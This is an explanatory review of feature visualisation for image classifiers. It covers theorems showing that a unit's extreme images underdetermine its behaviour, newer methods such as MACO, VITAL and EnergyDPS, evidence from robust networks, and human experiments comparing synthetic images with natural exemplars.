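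A decoder is any rule that turns the four things into a guess at the whole function. It could be a formula, a second network or a person's judgement, and the proofs hold however sophisticated it is. Its error is the largest difference between the guessed activation and the true activation across all possible images.

This set-up gives feature visualisation more information than it has in practice. Published images rarely include the minimum, and a search usually stops at a high local maximum with no way to confirm that it is the highest. If prediction fails even with the exact extremes, a better search will not make it succeed.

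### Different units with the same extremes

One decoder ignores the images and guesses the midpoint, (f<sub>min</sub> + f<sub>max</sub>)/2, for every input. The true activation always lies between f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub>, so this guess is wrong by at most half the range (Proposition 1). No decoder can guarantee a smaller error, either for functions in general or for several narrower classes that include neural networks (Theorem 1).

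To see why, take an image with a single pixel of brightness x, and two units whose activations are x<sup>10</sup> and 1 − (1 − x)<sup>10</sup>. Both activations increase with x, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so the two units have the same minimally and maximally activating images.

| Brightness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x<sup>10</sup> | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 1 |
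| 1 − (1 − x)<sup>10</sup> | 0 | 0.944 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |

One unit stays near 0 until almost the end, and the other jumps to near 1 almost at once. A decoder receives the same four things for both units, so it must give the same estimate for both. At x = 0.5, an estimate of 0.5 is wrong by about 0.5 for each unit, and any other estimate is wrong by more for one of them. If x measured the amount of fur in a photograph, both units would have the same visualisation, a picture full of fur, but the first would respond only to a picture that was almost entirely fur, while the second would respond to a modest patch.

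Geirhos and colleagues build a similar pair out of straight lines for any given extremes. One function stays at its minimum until halfway between x<sub>min</sub> and x<sub>max</sub> and then climbs, while the other climbs over the first half and then stays at its maximum. At the halfway point they are a full range apart. Theorem 1 states the result in general form: for every decoder D and every f in the class, some f′ in the same class has Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

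max<sub>x</sub> |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f′<sub>max</sub> − f′<sub>min</sub>)/2

Theorem 2 covers the easiest task, telling whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Unless f is constant, some function in the class has the same extremes as f, and the decoder places that function's activation on the wrong side of the midpoint for at least one input. The single-pixel units illustrate this too, since 0.001 and 0.999 lie on opposite sides of 0.5.

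Both theorems concern the worst input, which might not matter much if the error were large only there. Geirhos and colleagues write that they could prove the same for other measures of error, such as the average, because these measures are equivalent up to a constant. They are not equivalent for functions in general, since a narrow spike can make the largest error big while hardly changing the average. In the single-pixel example, though, the units differ by 9/11 on average, or about 0.82, so any guess is wrong by at least 0.41 on average for one of them.

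### What a user would need to know in advance

Prediction becomes possible only if the user already knows that the function is of a very simple kind. Geirhos and colleagues work through these classes:

| Class of function | Meaning | Can a user predict f(x), exactly or closely? | Can a user tell which extreme f(x) is nearer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function | No assumption | No | No |
| Neural network | Layers of weighted sums and simple functions | No | No |
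| Trained network | A network that predicts some dataset as well as possible | No | No |
| Lipschitz, with known L | Activation changes at a limited rate | No | Only for small L |
| Piecewise affine | Straight or flat pieces joined together | No | No |
| Monotonic | Never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| Convex | Bends only upwards | No | No |
| Affine, several inputs | A weighted sum plus a constant | No | No |
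| Affine, one input | A straight line | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | The same everywhere | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that, apart from corner cases, every function in the class has the same extremes as one that the decoder gets badly wrong. Affine functions of several inputs have more exceptions than the other classes. "Yes" means that a decoder can recover every function in the class exactly, as two known points determine a straight line.

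For convex functions, the paper proves an error of at least a quarter of the range instead of half, because a convex function cannot rise above the straight line between its extremes. The error can be larger than this bound, since x and x<sup>50</sup> are both convex and share both extremes, but at x = 0.9 they equal 0.9 and about 0.005, so any guess is wrong by at least about 0.45 for one of them.

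A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose a unit gives 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If L is 1, the function must be a straight line between these two points. If L is 2, the activation at x = 0.5 could still be 0 or already be 1, so the extremes do not determine its value there. The user can still tell which extreme the activation is nearer to for half of all inputs, because it cannot pass 0.5 before x = 0.25 or be below 0.5 after x = 0.75. If L is 10, the user can tell this only for the lowest and highest 5% of inputs.

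Ordinary classifiers probably have very large constants, because a very small change to an image can create an adversarial example. Robust networks are trained to keep the same answer under such changes, so their constants should be smaller. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect more informative visualisations from robust networks, but does not guarantee them.

Affine functions of several inputs seem about as simple as a unit could be. Let x<sub>1</sub> measure the fur in an image and x<sub>2</sub> the eyes, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare two units:

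f(x) = 0.9x<sub>1</sub> + 0.1x<sub>2</sub>

g(x) = 0.1x<sub>1</sub> + 0.9x<sub>2</sub>

The functions f and g both have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), so they have the same visualisation, fur with eyes. But at (1, 0), fur without eyes, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The visualisation therefore doesn't show whether a unit responds mainly to fur or to eyes, and the first picture of unit 143, GoogLeNet's fur detector, had the same problem. In one of their proofs, Geirhos and colleagues write that the extremes fully determine an affine function whose minimum is at (0, 0). f and g are a counterexample to that claim, but the theorem is unaffected because it relies on functions with extremes at other corners of the square.

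### Faithful pictures and taste

These proofs hold whether x<sub>max</sub> is an attractive picture of a dog or a field of speckle. Critics who treat the unconstrained image as the most faithful one may be right about the unit's peak, but even the true maximum would not determine most of the unit's behaviour. Human taste can therefore be only part of the reason why a picture misleads.

A prior can even add information. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a penalty might make affine functions recoverable, and the fur and eyes example shows how. Suppose the program subtracts the squared-pixel penalty of Simonyan and colleagues with λ = 0.5, which is 0.5(x<sub>1</sub>² + x<sub>2</sub>²), from the activation. The search then ends at (0.9, 0.1) for f and at (0.1, 0.9) for g, so each picture displays its unit's weights. Without the penalty, both pictures were true maxima, but the viewer could not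 tell the units apart.

This counts against the claim that every constraint makes an image less faithful. It does not justify priors in general, because the viewer has to know that the unit is affine, and deep units are not affine.

### Trained networks and the worst case

The theorems concern what a decoder can be guaranteed to get right, so a decoder could still be right about many actual units. People predict better than chance which of two photographs activates a unit more when the choice is between extreme cases. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between this result and the theorems, because a viewer cannot know in advance whether they will read a given unit correctly.

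The row for trained networks also covers less than its name suggests. Geirhos and colleagues could choose any dataset for the proof, and they chose one with inputs spread evenly over all possible images, nearly all of which are noise. Training on photographs might produce more predictable units. They leave this question open, but point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

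They also ran a small test, on 84 units of GoogLeNet, of whether simpler units are easier to interpret. Starting from photographs that already activated a unit strongly, they ran the usual search and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score). A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight path, showed no relationship with interpretability. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it is weak, since only one of the two measures supports the idea.

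Oikarinen and Weng (2024) provide better evidence about trained networks in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They switched off the channels of a trained ResNet50 one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of error that takes confidence into account) changed on each ImageNet validation image. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the channel.

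| Images included | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top images account for more than their proportional share of the effect, but other images account for most of it. The exact shares may be somewhat misleading, because the measure adds up the size of every change, helpful or harmful, and many tiny changes may be incidental.

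Oikarinen and Weng also found that the images that activate a channel most strongly can differ in content from those that activate it less. One channel near the end of the network responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. They used photographs, so no prior had shaped the images. A perfect feature visualisation of this channel would probably show snow and no dogs.

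### Adding to the extremes

Researchers usually look at several synthesised images and some natural exemplars, rather than a single image. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the impossibility result still holds in principle, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks yet behave differently close to them. But each added image rules out some functions, and that may be enough to suggest a hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues, like Crook, recommend the images for exploration, but not for confirmation.

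Minimising a unit reveals concepts that suppress it, which maximising it tends to leave out. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study units that encode an absence, meaning their activation falls when a certain concept appears in the image. The "Irish setter" output, for example, may fall when the image contains another breed's snout. An image that maximises this output contains no such snouts, so a viewer cannot learn from it that they matter. Hesse and colleagues therefore also synthesise an image that minimises the unit. They measure the unit before negative values are replaced with zero, because afterwards a suppressed unit looks the same as an inactive one.

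They tested the idea on a small hand-built network in which one output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. The least activating inputs revealed the subtraction, while the most activating ones did not. Showing the least activating image as well therefore helps, but it doesn't remove the limit, because Theorems 1 and 2 already allow for a viewer who sees both images.

Sampling images at random gives information about the whole range of a unit's activations. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proves guarantees for methods that use a random sample to match a unit with a concept from a fixed list. Suppose a researcher counts the unit as active or inactive on each image and measures how often this agrees with the presence or absence of each concept. With 10,000 images and 1,000 candidate concepts,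 the paper's formula gives at least a 95% chance that every measured rate is within about 0.023 of the true rate.

This does not conflict with Theorem 1, because its guarantee covers typical images, not every possible image. The guarantee is also much weaker for some measures when a concept is rare. One such measure is how often an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. If only one image in a thousand contains the concept, the margin for a single concept is about 0.43, too wide to be useful.

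Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a related result for explanations of single decisions. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of candidate functions, measured by how well the set can fit random labels. If a user knows only that the function is differentiable, its gradient at the input being explained is not informative, because a tiny change to a function near that input can give it any gradient there without changing its values elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the function has small gradients and curvature.

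Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead vouch for an explanation throughout a region around the input. For feature visualisation, a developer could similarly publish the activations of images near the peak. These would distinguish the two single-pixel units, since at x = 0.9 one has an activation of 0.35 and the other almost exactly 1.

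## Experiments that vary the prior, the network and the input

The proofs show that a unit's extremes guarantee little, but they don't show how much of a particular picture comes from the prior. Experiments can address this by changing the prior, the network or the input while holding the others fixed. Researchers have visualised one network under different priors and different networks under the same prior. They have also compared one network's activations on visualisations and photographs.

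### One network under different priors

Olah and colleagues had already compared images stored as waves with images stored as pixels. Their full recipe gave clear pictures for GoogLeNet, but it works badly on many newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied the wave-based method to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and made ten pictures for each of its 1,000 categories. On average, the pictures had much more energy in fine waves than ImageNet photographs. The team did not observe this excess in older networks.

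Their own method, MACO, fixes the amount of energy in each wave. Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO builds the image as

x = F<sup>−1</sup>(r · e<sup>iφ</sup>)

where r is the list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases and F<sup>−1</sup> converts waves back into pixels. The program sets r to the average magnitudes of ImageNet photographs and leaves it there, so the search can change only φ. There is no penalty and no λ to choose. At each of 256 steps the program also crops the image at random, to about a quarter on average, and adds a little noise.

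MACO takes only the average strength, or magnitude, of each wave from real photographs. These averages contain no shapes, and with random phases they produce something like a cloudy texture. If a beak appears in the picture, the network's gradient must have arranged the phases to form it. For the same reason, fixing the magnitudes cannot guarantee a natural-looking image, although Fel and colleagues describe the constraint as keeping the results within the space of natural images. The team chose to fix the magnitudes because experiments had shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase, so human perception did influence the design.

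Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the wave-based method and a plain pixel search on three networks, using three scores. Plausibility measures how far a visualisation lies from photographs of its category in a network's intermediate layers. FID, a standard measure of realism, compares a set of synthesised images with a set of photographs by the features that a separate network extracts from them. Transferability is the percentage of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended category. MACO did best on all three scores. For ResNetV2, one of the networks, six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO's pictures, compared with between 20% and 64% of the wave-based ones.

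FID and transferability measure how realistic or recognisable a picture is. If a network relied on a shortcut that other classifiers lacked, a faithful picture of the shortcut would score badly on both. Plausibility comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it uses activations, but it also gives worse scores to pictures unlike typical photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network, and that showing a spurious feature may require a picture that departs from natural statistics and therefore scores worse.

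They also removed parts of MACO one after another on a transformer called FlexiViT. One of these parts was a mask that makes areas of the image transparent if the search has hardly changed them.

| Version | FID (lower is closer to photographs) | Activation of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| without the mask | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| without the mask or the crops | 299.2 | 8.18 |
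| without the mask, crops or noise | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Wave-based method | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| without random transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the activation but made the images less like photographs, a trade-off the critics would expect. However, the full version of MACO gives both a higher activation and a better FID than the full wave-based method, so changing the prior can improve realism and activation together.

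The comparison left out generators and other learned priors. Fel and colleagues explain that such a prior keeps every result close to real photographs and would inevitably score better for realism. A generator would score well even if the network under study contributed little, so the scores cannot show whether the generator's picture is faithful.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) synthesises images by matching the network's responses to reference photographs instead of maximising the activation. Geirhos and colleagues had suggested abandoning maximisation as one possible way around their theorems. For an output unit, the references are random photographs of the category. For a unit inside the network, they are the crops of training photographs that excite the unit most. VITAL records how strongly the channels in a few layers respond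 to these references, then adjusts the synthesised image until it produces a similar spread of responses in those channels.

The program compares two spreads by sorting each one, then pairing the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ear channel gives 0, 8, 9 and 10 at four positions in the synthesised image, which contains three ears, and 0, 0, 1 and 7 at four positions in a photograph of one ear. The differences are 0, 8, 8 and 3, and the average squared difference is 34.25. To reduce this, the search has to remove two of the ears. The remaining ear can be anywhere, because sorting discards positions. Matching spreads in this way is how VITAL avoids the repeated parts that often fill a conventional visualisation.

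VITAL takes much more from photographs than MACO does. Its pictures are partly summaries of natural exemplars, so they could repeat the exemplars' main fault, for example by showing the grass around a bird in the picture of a beak unit. To counter this, Görgün and colleagues use a separate method that works backwards from the chosen unit and estimates how relevant each earlier activation was to it. The program then matches activation multiplied by relevance. In one example, a channel responded strongly to the background of a photograph but was hardly relevant to a later unit that detects ears. With relevance scores, the program left the background feature out of the picture. These scores are estimates, and errors in them could make the picture less faithful to what the unit detects.

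The team tested the pictures by giving them back to the network and also to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For ResNet50 the results were:

| Images | ResNet50 chooses the right category | CLIP chooses the right category |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that ResNet50 classifies correctly | – | 69.1% |
| Wave-based method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
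| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |

The first column of results shows whether the picture activates the intended category more than any other. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* showed that noise can also meet it. The CLIP column is closer to a test of legibility, and its results can differ widely from those in the first column. With DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations, ResNet50 recognised all of the pictures while CLIP recognised fewer than a third. For DenseNet121, the figures were 100% and 10%.

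A high CLIP score doesn't show that a picture is faithful either. When the team visualised a vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's pictures and 64.8% of the real photographs, probably because VITAL's pictures show a category's typical features without the clutter of an ordinary photograph. Görgün and colleagues also report a much better FID for VITAL than for MACO on most networks, but note that this score is aligned with their objective. In one part of a 58-person study, participants rated how closely a picture of an inner unit resembled the image crops that activated it most. This favours VITAL, which uses such crops as its target.

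Görgün and colleagues' figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with those from its developers. Fel and colleagues, who developed MACO, found that other classifiers recognised most of its ResNetV2 pictures. In the later comparison by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 recognised only 29.4% of the MACO pictures made for it. The two teams used different networks and probably different settings. Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 224 pixels, while the original paper describes 512-pixel images. A ranking of methods may therefore depend on who chooses the settings.

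### Sampling from a diffusion model

EnergyDPS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the strongest prior of the three. They warn that hand-made penalties bias the picture, and they also object to looking for a single best image. The highest-scoring image can be untypical of the images that excite a unit. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every real sequence contains about 400 tails.

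They therefore look for a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they want the one closest to p by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e<sup>βs(x)</sup>

where β is larger when the required activation is higher. The formula keeps the natural distribution but gives more weight to images that excite the unit. With invented numbers, suppose that nine photographs in ten do not activate a wing unit, that the tenth shows a wing and gives 2, and that a noise image gives 12 but has a natural probability of one in a trillion.

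| β | Photographs without wings | Photographs with wings | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 85% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 99% |

With a moderate β, the distribution consists mostly of photographs with wings. If β is too large, it consists mostly of noise, even though noise was extremely improbable at the start. The principle therefore still requires someone to choose how much activation to demand by setting β.

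The program draws images from q with a diffusion model. At each step from noise to picture, the model predicts the finished image, and the program runs this prediction through the network under study to compute the gradient of the unit's activation. It then takes the usual diffusion step, plus a small step in the direction of the gradient. The diffusion model thus supplies p(x), including what it has learned about objects, lighting and backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss evidence that the network uses but that does not look natural.

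The paper applies EnergyDPS to DINOv3, a recent vision model, using directions found by a variant of a sparse autoencoder. It also tests MACO and DiffExplainer, which adjusts a text prompt until a diffusion model produces images that activate the unit. Each method was tuned to reach about the same activation, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM, are general measures of image quality, which the paper describes as stand-ins for "perceptual interpretability and aesthetic plausibility".

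| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 |

These are averages over 100 randomly chosen directions. Images from EnergyDPS look better at a similar activation, as expected of a diffusion model. Six raters, two of them AI models, also found that these images conveyed a shared concept more clearly, scoring them at least about 2.9 out of 4, compared with about 2 for most of the others. The raters were judging legibility, and their descriptions could not be checked against a correct answer.

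In an experiment from the same paper that is more informative about the prior, Zhou and colleagues kept the same unit and held its activation between about 16 and 18, but added guidance from CLIP towards a fixed text prompt. As the images' match with the prompt rose from about 4 to about 41 on CLIP's scale, their content changed markedly. The unit's activation barely changed, so it could not have determined what the images showed. The example concerns one unit and a deliberately intrusive form of guidance, but it shows that a high activation reported beside a published image does not rule out an outside influence on what the image shows.

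| Method | Taken from real images | Search | Main scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator of Nguyen and colleagues | A model that produces realistic images | Maximises activation | Visual judgement of colour and structure |
| MACO, by Fel and colleagues | The average strength of each wave | Maximises activation | Mostly realism, partly similarity of activations |
| VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues | Activations on selected photographs | Matches those activations | Recognisability and realism |
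| EnergyDPS, by Zhou and colleagues | A diffusion model's knowledge of images | Samples images with high activation | Image quality at similar activation |

These experiments support the critics' claim that the prior has a large effect on the picture, and their scores give researchers another reason to prefer pictures that look natural. They provide less evidence about whether the content stays the same when the prior changes, because most of the scores compare quality rather than content. Researchers could test this directly by asking people to match pictures of the same unit made under different priors.

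### One prior under different networks

Comparing networks gives more direct evidence about what the network contributes. If researchers run the same search with the same constraints on two networks, a consistent difference between the images has to come from the networks.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, made this comparison with two versions of ResNet50. They trained one in the standard way, to reduce its average loss on the training photographs. They trained the other to be robust, by solving

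min<sub>θ</sub> E [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> loss<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a photograph, y for its category and δ for a change to the pixels whose overall size is at most ε. For each photograph, the training procedure looks for the δ that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photograph.

The researchers then searched for images that maximised the activation of units in each network's second-to-last layer, without penalties, random movements or retouching. The standard network gave patterns that looked meaningless and often hardly differed from the starting image. The robust network gave easily recognisable features. A given unit produced the same concept whether the search began from noise or from various photographs, and the test photographs that activated it most strongly also contained that concept.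 The main experiments used a reduced version of ImageNet, but Engstrom and colleagues report nearly identical results for networks trained on the full collection.

A related experiment started from one photograph and changed it until the network's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to a second photograph. With the standard network, the result usually still looked like the first photograph. With the robust network, it came to resemble the second, even when that photograph belonged to a category absent from training. The robust network's activations also stayed far from the target until the search could make changes much larger than those used in training. This suggests that robust training changes what the network responds to in general, not only how it behaves very close to each training photograph.

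The search used no prior on the image, so a prior cannot explain why the robust network's pictures are legible. This is strong evidence that legible visualisations are not always products of the researchers' constraints. It also weakens the claim that legibility is inversely proportional to faithfulness. The trade-off between the two depends on the network, as Ilyas and colleagues' work implies.

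Human preferences still enter, but earlier, during training. Engstrom and colleagues call robust training a prior on the features a network can learn. They say that training a network to ignore changes to which people are insensitive should lead it to use features more like those of human vision. The preference then alters the network itself, so a legible picture can be an accurate record of a network trained to respond to things people find legible. The picture does not show what a standard network responds to, and robust networks tend to be slightly less accurate.

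Visualisations of robust networks can also be told apart from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from a standard network's visualisations. Without retraining, it was still right 99.2% of the time when the visualisations came from a robust ResNet50. However, the robust network's activations for visualisations and photographs were closer than those in a standard network, where visualisations usually excite a unit much more than any photograph does. For some units in the robust network, a few photographs gave slightly higher activations than the visualisation. A robust network's visualisations are therefore less likely to show responses that never occur in normal use.

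Comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret. When Görgün and colleagues ran MACO on several networks, ConvNeXt assigned 66% of the pictures to the right category, ResNet50 29% and DenseNet121 only 9%. But DenseNet121 classified 99.9% of VITAL's pictures correctly, so its low score with MACO doesn't show that it represents its categories poorly. MACO may suit some architectures better than others. A network with untrained weights would be a useful control, because any structure in its pictures would have to come from the architecture, the prior or the starting image. Muzellec and colleagues studied an untrained copy of ResNet50, but they measured its gradients and did not synthesise images from it.

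### One network on visualisations and photographs

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show something unrelated to its normal behaviour, while its accuracy barely changes (in one case from 69.1% to 68.7%). They do not think such tampering is common, but the result led them to ask whether ordinary networks also process visualisations and photographs differently.

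To find out, they compared activations throughout Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They chose output units because these have a known meaning. If a visualisation of the "cat" output shows what makes the network recognise cats in photographs, it should excite roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do, such as units for fur or paws.

For each layer, they measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the layer's activations for each of two images, from lowest to highest, and compares the ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

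ρ = 1 − 6Σd<sub>i</sub>² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of activations and d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the two ranks of activation i. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and opposite orders give −1. Suppose a layer has five activations, which one cat photograph ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If a second photograph ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 0.9. If a visualisation ranks them 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, it is −0.3.

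Raw correlations are hard to interpret because any two photographs share some properties. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put each layer on a common scale:

similarity = (v − d) / (c − d)

Here v is the average correlation between a category's visualisations and its photographs, c is the average for two photographs of the same category, and d is the average for photographs of different categories. A similarity of 1 means that the visualisations resemble the category's photographs as much as those photographs resemble one another. A similarity of 0 means that visualisations of cats, for example, resemble photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes do. If c were 0.5, d 0.3 and v 0.32, the similarity would be 0.1.

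The test covered 138 layers and sublayers, with ten categories chosen at random and ten visualisations of each. The researchers used only photographs that the network classified correctly, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs. They estimated that comparing photographs of every pair of different categories would have taken about 1,800 years.

Similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and then rose. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same overall result. The low values in the middle matter more than the rise near the end, because the search maximises an output unit and the last layers have to produce that output somehow. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from a photograph in its edges and colours, but expect the two to share textures and object parts. They conclude that feature visualisation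 "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The experiment used one network, one visualisation method (that of Olah and colleagues) and only output units. It did not test pictures of middle-layer units, such as a fur unit, and those pictures have fewer layers in which to diverge from photographs. It also did not directly test MACO, VITAL or robust networks.

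Geirhos and colleagues used two other collections of photographs to test whether visualisations fail simply because they are unlike the training data. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only things outside those categories. In both, photographs of the same category were much more similar to one another than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the visualisations may be much further from the training data than either collection is.

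The measure may also exaggerate the difference. It treats each channel at each position as a separate number, giving 802,816 numbers in the largest layer, so an eye in the top left and an eye in the bottom right can activate the same channel but affect different numbers. Photographs also vary in layout, but photographers often put the subject near the centre, whereas a visualisation may repeat eyes across the whole frame. Comparing the average activation of each channel would show how much of the difference is due to layout.

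Even a perfect explanation might not reach a similarity of 1. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble one another partly because they contain sky. A picture that isolated the causes of the "aeroplane" output might leave the sky out, as defenders say it should, and would then be less similar to the photographs. But this does not easily explain values near 0 in the layers that detect parts, because an isolated wing should still excite units that respond to wings in photographs.

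The test is good evidence that the 2017 method's pictures of output units do not reproduce the usual processing in GoogLeNet's middle layers, but weaker evidence about the technique in general. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new method run the test, but the main results for VITAL and EnergyDPS are based on other scores. Görgün and colleagues ran a related check on one late layer by mapping activations for five dog breeds in two dimensions. VITAL's pictures fell near the centre of the correct cluster of photographs, while the wave-based ones gathered at a single point away from all the clusters.

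*Feature Accentuation* (2024) did adopt the test, with Pearson correlation as the measure. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever excites the chosen unit. Its formula is

x* = argmax<sub>x</sub> [a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x<sub>0</sub>)‖]

where a(x) is the unit's activation, x<sub>0</sub> is the original photograph and h gives the activations of an earlier layer. The penalty grows as the network's response in that layer moves away from its response to the photograph. At each step the program applies the same random crops to both images and averages the results over 16 of them.

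Conventional visualisations again did badly, but the accentuated images passed the test. On average, they resembled photographs of their category more closely than the photographs resembled one another. A synthesised image can therefore pass even when the network is not robust and the program uses no generator. This result is partly built into the method, which starts from a photograph and penalises departures from its activations. But a very large λ gave worse results in the later layers than a moderate one, so closeness to the starting photograph isn't the whole explanation. The moderate setting seems to let the search add features that other photographs of the category contain.

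Geirhos and colleagues call passing the test a necessary but not sufficient condition for a picture to be a correct explanation. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass could pass as a visualisation of a unit that responds only to the grass. *Feature Accentuation* gives an example from its own method. Starting from a photograph of an iguana, the program could increase the "school bus" output and produce bus-like features. A viewer might conclude that something about the iguana excites that output, but the photograph suppresses it more than almost any other.

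## Whether the images help people predict what a unit does

A viewer who draws the wrong conclusion from a picture, as with the iguana and the school bus, will make wrong predictions about how the network responds to other images. Since 2020, researchers have tested people's predictions directly by showing them images meant to explain a unit, then asking which of two new images activates it more. If visualisations reflected only human taste, people who saw them would do no better than people who didn't.

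### One trial

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to test how well people predict the activations of units inside a network, rather than its final decisions. They used channels of GoogLeNet as the units and called the explanatory images "references".

Suppose the unit detects fur. On the right of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and on the left, nine that activate it least. In one version of the task, the references are synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe, perhaps swirling hair on the right and smooth, shiny shapes on the left. In the other, they are natural exemplars, perhaps terriers on the right and cars on the left. In the centre are two new photographs, say a spaniel and a teapot, one from the top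 of the unit's range of activations and one from the bottom. The participant chooses the photograph that belongs with the references on the right by clicking 1, 2 or 3 beside it, where 3 means very confident. The program then shows the correct answer.

A participant who guesses will be right half the time. Borowski and colleagues made the task easy by taking both photographs from the extremes, because they wanted to find out how much the images could help at most.

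### Photographs do better

Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. The margins in the table are two standard errors of the participants' average.

| References | Synthetic images | Natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

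Participants scored 82% with the synthetic images and close to 50% without any references, so the images carry some information about the units. This rules out the most extreme version of the critics' claim. If participants knew the answer in some trials and guessed in the rest, an 82% score would mean they knew it in 64% of trials.

Natural exemplars, which the researchers included only as a simple baseline, did better in every comparison in the table. On the same assumption about guessing, 92% accuracy means participants knew the answer in 84% of trials. With natural exemplars, participants were also much more often very confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. The advantage held in most layers, from those that detect stripes and colours to those that detect parts of objects.

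The benefit of synthetic images is also less certain than it appeared in the first experiment. The score with the same arrangement of synthetic images was ten points lower in the second experiment, while the score with photographs hardly changed. Both groups of participants were small.

### Hand-picked units and clear pictures

Critics had suspected that published galleries show only the units that look good. To test this, Borowski and colleagues compared randomly chosen units with units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as particularly interpretable. For two late layers without a suitable example, they chose a unit themselves. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant with either synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59).

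The result suggests that galleries of selected units do not greatly exaggerate how informative the technique is. But it comes from ten people and one type of channel, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also does not address selection among several runs for the same unit, or Crook's point that researchers keep the methods whose output they like. Units with clearer pictures were hardly easier to predict, so if the result is right, choosing units by eye is a poor way to find predictable ones.

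Knowledge of neural networks made no significant difference either (p = 0.44). Borowski and colleagues had expected experts to do better, but people without a technical background scored about as well.

The researchers also asked participants how intuitive they found the synthetic images as explanations of photographs that strongly activate a unit. The ratings varied widely and were neutral on average. Participants rated three units both before and after the experiment, and the ratings rose significantly for only one. In conversation, participants called some images intuitive and said others matched no concept they could understand. A few found the images exhausting. Four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought.

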